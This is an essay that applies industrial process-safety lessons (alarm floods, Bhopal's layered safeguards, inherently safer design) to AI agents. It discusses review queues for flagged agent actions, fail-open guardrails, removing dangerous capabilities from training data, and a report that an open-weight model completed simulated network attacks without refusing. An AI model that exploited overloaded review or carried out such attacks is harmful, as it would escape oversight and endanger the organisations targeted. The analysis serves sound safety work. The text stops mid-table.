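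In the 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators faced 275 alarms. If they had split them equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with control screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it needed to shut down.

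In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. The current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ABB, which makes control systems, summarises its main limits:

- In steady operation, an operator should get fewer than one alarm every ten minutes on average.
- In the first ten minutes after a major upset, there should be fewer than ten.

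The rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the second limit. The limits reflect how long an operator takes to notice an alarm, find the cause, decide what to do, do it, and check that it worked. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, about 150 alarms a day is acceptable on this basis. Emerson, another maker of control systems, gives a typical target of under 288 a day for each operator and calls for action only above 432. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but all these figures are far below what operators have faced in emergencies. HPOG, an oil and gas group that studies human performance, says operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list.

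The guide also affects who is blamed when an operator misses an important alarm. ABB explains that managers who have failed to bring alarm rates down to a reasonable level cannot hold the operator accountable.

Reducing the load can be fairly easy, because a few alarms often cause most of it. At one petrochemical plant that HPOG describes, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity. One went off 921 times in a week, or almost once every ten minutes, which was nearly the operator's limit by itself. After a review, the plant's average alarm rate fell by 26 per cent.

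### The start-up at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the start-up procedure. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains why they did not notice how high the liquid had risen. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the control system showed 2.4 metres and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The operator's screen showed how much liquid was leaving the unit, but not how much was entering it.

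The liquid spilled over into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened the relief valves. They discharged into a disposal drum that was too small, and liquid shot out of its open stack. A vapour cloud formed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 37 metres from the drum, and injured 180 other people.

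The operators were overloaded as well as the drum. A staffing assessment had recommended an extra control-room operator for every start-up of the unit, but BP did not assign one. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the CSB thinks they were probably tired.

BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and another 25 per cent in 2005, and the central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. A BP spokesman noted that the company's own inquiry had not listed funding decisions among the root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*, a trade-press article on the investigation.

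It is hard to prove what a larger budget would have changed. The second target also came too late to have caused disrepair that was already years old. The clearest link between cost and the explosion is the disposal drum. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. A proper flare system also includes a drum large enough to hold the liquid.

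### Accidents outside routine operation

Practitioners often say that most major accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or maintenance. The Process Improvement Institute puts the share at 70 to 80 per cent. As evidence, Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, report that 69 per cent of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happened in non-routine operation. They also cite a poll of more than 50 clients of the institute, where Bridges works, which found 70 per cent, and a range of 60 to 75 per cent for 1970 to 1989. These figures support "about 70 per cent" better than "70 to 80".

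Bridges and Marshall add that continuous plants are typically shut down for 5 per cent of the year or less, and conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely in non-routine operation. If 69 per cent of accidents happen in 5 per cent of the time and 31 per cent in the other 95, the risk per hour is about 42 times higher, which is within their range. But the 69 per cent includes accidents during maintenance on a running plant, and the 5 per cent doesn't include the time spent on that maintenance. If all non-routine work took up 20 per cent of the time, the risk per hour would be only about nine times higher.

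Other figures are lower. CSB's *Safety Digest* repeats an estimate that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, and cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of the incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The comparison also depends on what counts as routine. A 2022 compilation puts 75 per cent of incidents in routine operation, though it may count start-ups as routine. Non-routine operation is probably several times more dangerous per hour, but a factor of 30 to 50 is hard to defend.

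Start-ups can be expected to differ from normal operation because operators have less practice at them, and some safeguards are switched off or do not work fully until the plant is running normally. To study a start-up, a HAZOP team goes through the written procedure and asks what happens if someone skips a step or does it wrong. When Phillips rebuilt its Pasadena plant after the 1989 explosion, the team spent three and a half weeks on about 200 nodes in normal operation and another two and a half weeks on some 700 steps in the procedures.

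An email agent also has a kind of start-up. When it resumes after a three-hour outage, some customers in the backlog have written twice and others have phoned the staff. If it works through the emails as though they had just arrived, it may repeat changes that someone has already made.

### Cost, workload and the limit of safety

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how ordinary pressures can bring an organisation close to an accident. He pictured everyday practice as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The company goes out of business if practice crosses the first, staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, staff find easier ways of working to stay away from the second, and both pressures push practice towards the third.

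People notice costs and workload every day, but they usually can't see the safety limit until they cross it. Several safeguards can make the limit even harder to see, because a plant can lose one without any visible effect.

Texas City fits this account well, but almost any accident would in hindsight, and the model has no quantities for predicting the next one. Movement toward the limit is not inevitable. Airlines compete hard on price, yet flying has become much safer. Rasmussen thought organisations should make the limit visible and help people learn to work near it.

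Suppose a retailer requires a supervisor to approve any command affecting more than 20 records. The supervisor has too many commands to approve, so the retailer raises the threshold to 100 records. The work gets easier, nothing bad happens for months, and the change looks like a success. The retailer could get some idea of how much safety it had given up by counting how many commands affecting between 20 and 100 records later needed correcting.

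### When stopping also does harm

A chemical plant usually has a safe state, in which the hazard is no longer active. For the reactor, this means stopping the supply of ingredients while the cooling continues. The drawback is that the plant must later go through a start-up. An aircraft in flight has no such option, so it needs *graceful degradation*, which means giving up less important functions in stages while keeping the essential ones. On the day of the strike, the email agent could first stop answering general questions and then stop changing records, while still passing messages about the next day's deliveries to the staff.

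Software engineers often return to the previous version of a program when a new one causes trouble. Thomas and colleagues used this as an exercise in their STPA workshop and listed ways it could fail. The old version may need a database that no longer exists, or there may not be enough spare computing capacity to switch back. Overload can therefore make a safe state necessary and also prevent the system from reaching it. The engineer may also hesitate because the organisation values fast releases.

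Simply switching off an AI service may be unsafe in a hospital. Suppose the service sorts patients' messages by urgency, and 30 arrive every hour. When it fails, two nurses take over, and each can read 12 an hour. After a 78-minute outage, about eight messages are waiting. After eight hours there are 48, one of which might be about chest pain, and a new message has to wait two hours. The safe state is therefore a working substitute for the service, such as the two nurses and a simple program that moves messages with certain words to the front. For longer outages, the hospital also needs a third nurse to call on.

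Safeguards need a similar decision. If the retailer's mail filter can't keep up, it can either hold the messages it hasn't screened or deliver them. Security engineers call the first *failing closed* and the second *failing open*. For valves, "open" can be the safer choice, as with the reactor's cooling water. The retailer should probably hold the messages, since most customers can wait a few hours and an attacker could otherwise get past the filter by flooding it. The hospital should deliver its unscreened messages, but to a nurse and marked as unscreened.

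The worst case is when nobody has decided how a safeguard should behave under overload. A programmer may have written the filter so that a message passes unless the filter blocks it within ten seconds, without considering what happens when the filter is overloaded. The retailer can check for this by sending a test system more mail than the filter can handle. The same test would show whether failing closed adds to the load, for instance because the agent keeps reissuing blocked commands.

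### Faults in AI services

An AI service can also get worse without stopping, and its users may have no reason to switch to a substitute. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had degraded some of its Claude models' answers since August. The company stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but one of the faults spread through the system that distributes the load.

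On 5 August, 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. If one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

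The other two faults affected how the software chose the next piece of text. A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, sometimes removed the most probable choice. A workaround had hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

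The company published a similar account in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to its coding agent and related products:

| Change | Purpose | Result | Put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Shorter delays | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March: delete old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity | Faster, cheaper restarts | A fault deleted it at every turn, and the agent became forgetful | 10 April |
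| 16 April: an instruction to keep answers short | Less text | One test later showed a 3 per cent drop | 20 April |

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed. Anthropic had tested it, told users about it and let them change the setting back, but most kept the new default. Rasmussen's theory helps explain the pattern, because delay and cost are easy to measure, while the loss of quality became clear only after weeks of complaints. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and they do not show whether other suppliers have fewer faults or just publish less about them.

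Complete failures are easier to notice. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reported errors across at least five of the company's models. The problems lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The official updates did not name the cause. A retailer whose backup was another model from the same supplier could have had trouble with both. If emails arrived evenly around the clock, about 54 would have piled up in that time on a normal day and about 810 on the day of the strike.

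### Long tasks and long inputs

An AI agent may do worse on long tasks, partly because more steps give it more chances to make an error. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. To show that the agent's behaviour gets worse, a tester would have to find that its error rate per step rises as the task goes on.

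There is some evidence that language models become less reliable with long inputs and conversations. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was at the beginning or end. Those models are now obsolete, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current ones. In 2025 OpenAI said that the safeguards in a widely used product could become less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say how often this happened.

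The deleted reasoning in Claude Code is indirect evidence, because the agent became forgetful after losing part of its record, not because the record was too long. But agents that shorten their own records to save space could have the same problem. The retailer can test its agent by giving it the same 200 emails at the start of a session and again after 500 others, then comparing the number of errors.

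### More flagged actions than anyone can read

Suppose a company runs a fleet of AI agents, and its guardrails flag 2,000 actions a day for a person to check. Three reviewers can each read 100 a day, at just under five minutes each, so 1,700 remain unread. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the flagged actions are harmful, which makes 20 a day, and that the reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. The company then has several options:

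| Policy | Harmful actions carried out per day | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the unread actions | 0 | The queue grows by 1,700 a day |
| Reject the unread actions | 0 | 1,683 legitimate actions lost a day |
| Let the unread actions through | 17 | None |
| Read the 300 that look riskiest and let the rest through | 4, if the ranking catches 16 of the 20 | None |
| Read every irreversible action and a sample of the rest | 17, all reversible | Time spent undoing mistakes |

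Holding the actions can be less safe than it looks. After five days, 8,500 would be in the queue, and the reviewers would need 28 working days to clear them even if no more arrived. Someone would probably start approving them in bulk.

Rejecting the unread actions blocks 1,683 legitimate ones to prevent 17 harmful ones, or 99 for each. This is worth doing only if a harmful action does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That may be true of deleting a database, but probably not of sending a customer the wrong brochure, so the company should not apply one policy to every kind of action.

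The last policy in the table takes account of this. If 200 of the 2,000 actions are irreversible, the reviewers can read all of those and use the remaining 100 readings for a random sample of the others. They can also use the sample to estimate how much harm is getting through. If they find nothing harmful in it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent, so there could still be about 50 harmful actions a day among the 1,700 unread ones. If they still find nothing harmful after ten days of sampling, the bound falls to about five a day.

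If the reviewers tried to read everything, they would have only 43 seconds for each action, or about 14 actions each every ten minutes. IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, a rate too high for an operator to manage. The comparison is not exact, because reviewers don't also have a plant to run, but people under that pressure are likely to approve actions without reading them. The company would need 17 more reviewers to keep five minutes for each action.

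A team with enough capacity on average still needs spare capacity. If actions arrive at random and reading times vary, the average time to a decision is 1/(*c* − *d*) hours in a simple queueing model that treats the team as a single fast reader, where *c* is the number of actions the team can read per hour and *d* is the number that arrive per hour. A team that can read 300 actions in an eight-hour day takes about 8 minutes on average to reach a decision when 240 arrive, 48 minutes when 290 arrive, and 8 hours when 299 arrive.

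The company can also reduce the number of flags, as the petrochemical plant did with its alarms. If one badly written rule produces 1,200 flags, almost none of them for harmful actions, rewriting it would help more than hiring several reviewers. Otherwise, the company can limit the agents' work to what the reviewers can check, for example by stopping the agents from starting new tasks while more than 300 actions are waiting for review.

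## Removing a hazard instead of guarding against it

Any safeguard can fail, even a spring-loaded valve that no intruder can override. Chemical engineers therefore try, where they can, to design plants without the hazard, an approach they call *inherently safer design*. This approach works fairly well for an AI agent's permissions, but attempts to remove dangerous knowledge and skills from AI models have had mixed results.

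### "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak"

In a 1977 lecture, Trevor Kletz suggested that companies should eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures (AIChE, 2012). He wrote the article that followed in 1978, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", in response to the Flixborough explosion, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. Engineers now usually divide the approach into four principles.

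*Minimising* means keeping less of a dangerous substance. Many plants make a toxic intermediate in one step, use it up in the next, and store some for convenience. Kletz pointed out that the plant at Bhopal could have used its intermediate as fast as it made it. The worst leak would then have been "a few kilograms from a broken pipe", as Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* quotes him, rather than a hundred tons from a tank.

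To *substitute* is to use something less dangerous, such as water and detergent instead of a flammable solvent to clean equipment. To *moderate* is to use a dangerous substance in a milder form. AIChE's example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel made by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material to make it safer to handle. To *simplify* is to design problems out instead of adding equipment to deal with them. A vessel that can withstand the highest pressure its contents could produce doesn't need alarms and automatic valves to keep the pressure down.

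As in the machinery standard, design changes rank above added safeguards, because a hazard that has been removed needs no maintenance or attention. Even with its backup tank and non-return valve, the reactor from the earlier examples would lose all cooling about once in 40 years. Warming its contents by 1 °C takes 10 megajoules. If the engineers diluted the ingredients so that a whole batch could release at most 200 megajoules, the temperature could rise by at most 20 °C, from 80 to 100 °C. The mixture would stay below 110 °C, where it starts to decompose, even if the pump, the tank and every alarm failed together. The reactor would lose its cooling as often as before, but the worst result would be a spoiled batch.

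The protection lasts only as long as the recipe does. If a manager later makes the mixture stronger to increase output, the hazard returns.

### Deliveries, old plants and regulators

Removing a hazard in one place can create one somewhere else. Suppose a plant uses 1,000 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year and receives it in 20 rail deliveries of 50 tonnes. It switches to 100 lorry deliveries of 10 tonnes so that it can store less. If one delivery in 10,000 leaks while someone is connecting the hose, the plant can expect a leak about once in 100 years instead of once in 500. Each leak would probably be smaller, but the lorries also have to drive through towns. Whether the change is an improvement depends on who lives near the plant and along the road.

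Cost is another objection, especially in existing plants. Diluting the reactor's ingredients is cheap while the plant is still being designed, because the engineers can draw a larger vessel. Once the plant is running, the company must replace the vessel or accept a smaller output. For an old plant, an extra alarm may be the only improvement the owner can afford.

Regulators disagree about whether to require the approach. In *Don't Be Surprised by the Explosion Near Houston* (2017), Nicholas Ashford, an MIT professor who favours stronger rules, contrasts the European Union, which emphasises inherent safety, with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which declined to make it compulsory in 1996. In January 2017 the agency issued a rule that would have required some plants to assess whether safer options were practicable, but not to adopt them. It delayed the rule that June. New Jersey does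 require such reviews, but its definition of inherently safer technology also covers added controls and procedures, which blurs Kletz's distinction. A stricter requirement would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to judge whether a different chemical process would be safer overall, including deliveries to the plant.

### An agent that can do less

For an AI agent, the closest counterpart to a smaller stock is a shorter list of permissions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends "least privilege" for agents, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

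The furniture retailer's HAZOP recommended removing the email agent's right to delete records. The agent could still do much the same damage by overwriting every field in a record with blanks, so the retailer has to consider what the agent can do with its remaining commands. Counting an agent's tools can also be misleading, because an agent with a single tool that runs any program it writes can do far more than an agent with 50 tools that each look up one kind of record.

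Limiting the agent's access to data is still partly a safeguard, because a program enforces the limit and someone can configure it wrongly. Removing the data is more reliable. If a payment company handles card numbers and the retailer never stores them, the agent cannot disclose them, whatever its permissions. Part of the risk moves to the payment company, which presumably protects card numbers better than a furniture shop would.

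The retailer could also replace the general model with a narrow one that only sorts each email into one of 12 categories, such as address changes, and have an ordinary program do the rest. The model could still pick the wrong category, but hidden text in an email could not make it write a reply containing another customer's address. But staff would have to answer any email that fitted none of the categories. If that were 15 per cent of the 1,000 daily emails, answering those 150 by hand would take ten hours at four minutes each.

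A narrow model can be dangerous too. Protein language models learn from protein sequences and cannot do general tasks such as answering email, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that they could help someone design a hazardous pathogen.

Read-only access removes the hazard of wrong edits, although the agent could still disclose a record or mislead a customer. If the agent has to make changes, the retailer can moderate their effects by making them reversible. For example, the database could mark a closed account as inactive and erase it only after 30 days. The agent would close the wrong Maria Lopez's account just as often, but she could get it back. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time, so it protects less well than diluting the reactor's ingredients, which works even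 if nobody is watching.

### Training without the dangerous material

Limited permissions don't help when the person running a model wants it to do harm. This is a particular problem with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. Users can delete the filters around such a model, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

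O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. The strictest version used a list of suspicious terms to exclude about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance in one question format. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

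The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. No defence in the study withstood retraining combined with such information.

The method is ten times better than the alternatives but still not very good in absolute terms. The retraining used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to train a model.

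In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology. Restoring their medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring it after "unlearning", a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

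Removing tokens about a dangerous subject from a model's training data can make the model better at recognising requests about that subject. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same training in refusal, a model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

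The protein study is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model became noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its results for other proteins hardly changed. But most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza, a virus that people have good reason to worry about, were almost as good as before.

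Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. A chemical plant that has removed a substance can get it back only if someone buys more. Restoring what a model has lost similarly requires the missing data, but anyone can download the sequences of many viruses. Filtering should stay effective longer for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

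*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that even completely removing harmful information does not determine how quickly a model can learn it later, because safe data can also teach skills that the harmful task needs. In its experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models, rescaling some of an unfiltered model's internal numbers left its output unchanged but made it slower to retrain than a filtered model, so slow retraining does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

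### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removal on a much larger model that it was about to release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3, the company's earlier open-weight model, with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. During that work, the company noticed the model getting better at hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data and to security exercises in a stage where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

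Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In the test, a model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
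| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, because the removal took away only 9.5 of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

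The most likely reason is that finding and exploiting flaws depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The test is not conclusive, though, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and already had whatever K3 had learned about security, and some security material may have remained in the new training data. To separate these effects, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without security material, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. That would be extremely expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

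Later tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), confirm that the remaining ability is considerable. When the institute had models attack simulated company networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June under tight restrictions. On one small network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results do not show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended company.

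Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid making open-weight models the most capable hackers available, not to eliminate the hazard, and argued that defenders also benefit from access. By its own figures, it reduced hacking ability somewhat. But it cannot recall the weights, which it published in November, and anyone can try to train the missing skill back in. *CyberForge* (2026) shows that this kind of training works. It trained models on examples of flaws planted in real programs, and their scores on a security test rose by 3.3 to 14.7 points. The examples were all in C and C++, yet the models also improved in three other languages. *CyberForge* is meant for defenders, but an attacker could use the same method.

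### When the useful ability is the dangerous one

Hazards are difficult to remove from a general model mainly because the useful ability and the dangerous one may be the same. A programmer who asks a model to check code for flaws wants it to find the same flaws that an attacker would look for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models are useful because they acquire a broad range of knowledge and abilities. The report describes data filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but also notes its cost, its errors and the damage it can do to data quality.

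Removal seems to work best when the danger lies in specialised facts that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a particular virus spread more easily. It works much less well for general skills. Making a model bad at programming would probably make it bad at hacking too, but few people would want to use the model.

Process engineers have the same problem with fuel. A depot cannot substitute a liquid that doesn't burn, because customers buy petrol to burn it. The owner can store less petrol on site and put the tanks further apart, but safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection. The developer of a general programming model is in a similar position. The furniture retailer has an easier task because it doesn't need its agent's hacking skills. It cannot remove them from the supplier's model, but it can run the agent on a computer connected only to the mailbox and the customer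 database.

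## Layers of protection and their independence

A company that cannot remove a hazard usually installs several safeguards against it, so that one can fail without causing an accident. If the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, they will rarely all fail at once. But a single cause can disable several of them (a *common-cause failure*), and the company then has much less protection than it thinks.

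### Six safeguards at Bhopal

A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding 42 tonnes of the chemical. The tank reached as much as 200 °C, the pressure opened a safety valve, and about 40 tonnes escaped and drifted over nearby shanty towns. The state government's official death toll is 3,787, but BARPI's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), a French government report, cites estimates of 5,000 to 25,000.

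The plant had at least six safeguards against such a release:

| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid near 0 °C, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since June |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take liquid from a tank in trouble | Already held about a tonne |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby |
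| Flare | Burn the gas that left the scrubber | Dismantled for maintenance |
| Water curtain | Dilute gas in the open air | Reached 10 metres; the gas came out at 40 |

The flare had been out of use for a few days according to BARPI, but for about three months according to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* and Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. Repairing all the safety systems might not have been enough, because the scrubber was too small for the amount of gas that reached it.

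Some of the failures had a common origin. Turning off the refrigeration led to the loss of a second safeguard, the temperature alarm. The liquid warmed to between 15 and 20 °C, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985), and the alarm then rang constantly, so the staff disconnected it. The plant was also losing money, and a cost-cutting programme in 1983 had reduced its staff, maintenance and inspections.

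Bloch and Vaughen (2024) trace a less obvious connection in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*. The plant fed nitrogen into the tanks to keep out air and prevent fires. Because the nitrogen also kept moist air out of the vent pipes, the builders made them from ordinary steel, which was cheaper than stainless steel but could rust. When the transfer pumps gave trouble, the staff began using nitrogen pressure to push the liquid out of the tanks. Building up the pressure meant closing the vent valves, which stopped nitrogen from flowing into the pipes. The pipes rusted and the rust caused deposits that clogged them. The staff washed the pipes out with water, which was the most important substance to keep away from the tanks.

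Bloch and Vaughen think such washing probably let the water in. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, and the exact route remains in dispute. Either way, the plant had come to depend on one nitrogen supply for fire prevention, corrosion protection and pumping, and its use for pumping interfered with its use for corrosion protection.

### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which represent the conditions in which that safeguard fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019) depicts the disaster similarly, as a row of barriers that were missing, switched off or too small.

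The picture explains why a plant can run for years with several faulty safeguards, and why investigators of a major accident usually find more than one failure. Holes can line up because they share a cause, although the picture can make this look like bad luck. At Bhopal, they lined up partly because the same budget cuts had made several of them. To estimate how much protection the slices provide together, an engineer needs to know how large the holes are and whether they tend to be in the same place.

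### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates the probability that each layer of protection will fail. The Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020). British fuel depots adopted it widely after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed and caused an enormous explosion.

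An analyst takes one accident scenario, often from a HAZOP, and estimates how many times a year its initiating event happens. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by each layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the layer does not work when needed:

f = f₀ × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, each P belongs to one layer, and f is the frequency of the accident. If f is above the company's target, the company has to improve a layer or add one.

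In Chambers's example, a depot fills petrol tanks 50 times a year, and one time in 200 somebody opens the valves to the wrong tank. That happens 0.25 times a year, so without protection a tank could overflow every four years. If a high-level alarm fails one time in ten and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, the overflow frequency is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00025 a year, or once in 4,000 years.

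A tank can overflow because someone fills the wrong one, the level gauge sticks, or a ship delivers too much. Chambers has seen companies analyse just one cause, or analyse several and design only for the worst one. The analyst has to add the frequencies of all the causes. If five causes each lead to an overflow once in 4,000 years, the depot can expect one every 800 years.

### What counts as a layer

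Many safeguards do not qualify as layers in this calculation. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives three conditions:

- **Independence.** The layer must work whether or not the initiating event or another layer's failure has happened.
- **Effectiveness.** It must be able to prevent the accident by itself, which includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it in time.
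- **Auditability.** The company must have documents to prove all this.

Whether a safeguard is independent depends on the scenario. The petrol depot's high-level alarm, like the one on the propane vessel, takes its reading from the level gauge. It can therefore count as a layer when someone opens the wrong valves, but not when the gauge sticks.

People are the hardest layer to assess. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. But it gives no credit for an operator who is already part of another layer, relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other work to do at the time. Chambers, who helped assess the studies that fuel depots submitted after Buncefield, found that companies were often too optimistic. Many claimed credit for an operator who would notice the problem, without considering whether that person could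 do anything about it.

### Hidden failures and tests

If the valve on the reactor's roof tank sticks shut, the failure stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the reactor needs the water. The probability that the valve will be stuck when the reactor needs the water therefore depends on how often someone tests it.

Suppose the valve fails at a rate of λ per year and an engineer tests it every T years, repairing it if necessary. Straight after a test, the chance that the valve is stuck is zero. It then grows steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is

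P ≈ λT/2

as long as λT is small. With a failure rate of 0.04 a year and a yearly test, the average is 2 per cent, which is the figure in the reactor's fault tree. Monthly tests would reduce it to 0.17 per cent, and a test every five years would let it rise to about 10 per cent. With monthly tests, the reactor would lose all cooling about once in 63 years instead of once in 40. The improvement is modest because the non-return valve can still stick and the tank can still be empty.

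The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. An engineer who checks only that the valve's motor turns won't discover a blocked pipe behind it. The formula also leaves out the time when a safeguard is known to be out of service. A flare that is dismantled for three months of the year has a failure probability of at least 25 per cent, even if its parts never break.

Software guardrails can have hidden failures too. Suppose the retailer's mail filter crashes without warning twice a year, letting emails through unscreened. If someone sends a harmless test message once a month to see whether the filter blocks it, the filter is down 8 per cent of the time on average. With a daily test, that falls to about 0.3 per cent.

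Suppose also that the filter, when it is running, wrongly passes 3 per cent of the messages it should block. Testing more often does not reduce this share, so the total stays above 3 per cent. The filter and the agent could well make errors on the same emails, especially if both use similar language models.

### Four layers on a factory vehicle

Chambers includes a LOPA in the conceptual study of the driverless factory vehicle. In one scenario, the factory gradually changes, the vehicle's navigation software no longer matches its surroundings, and the vehicle is about to hit something. This happens 0.1 times a year, and the target for collisions is 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000 years. The vehicle has four layers:

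| Layer | Probability of failure |
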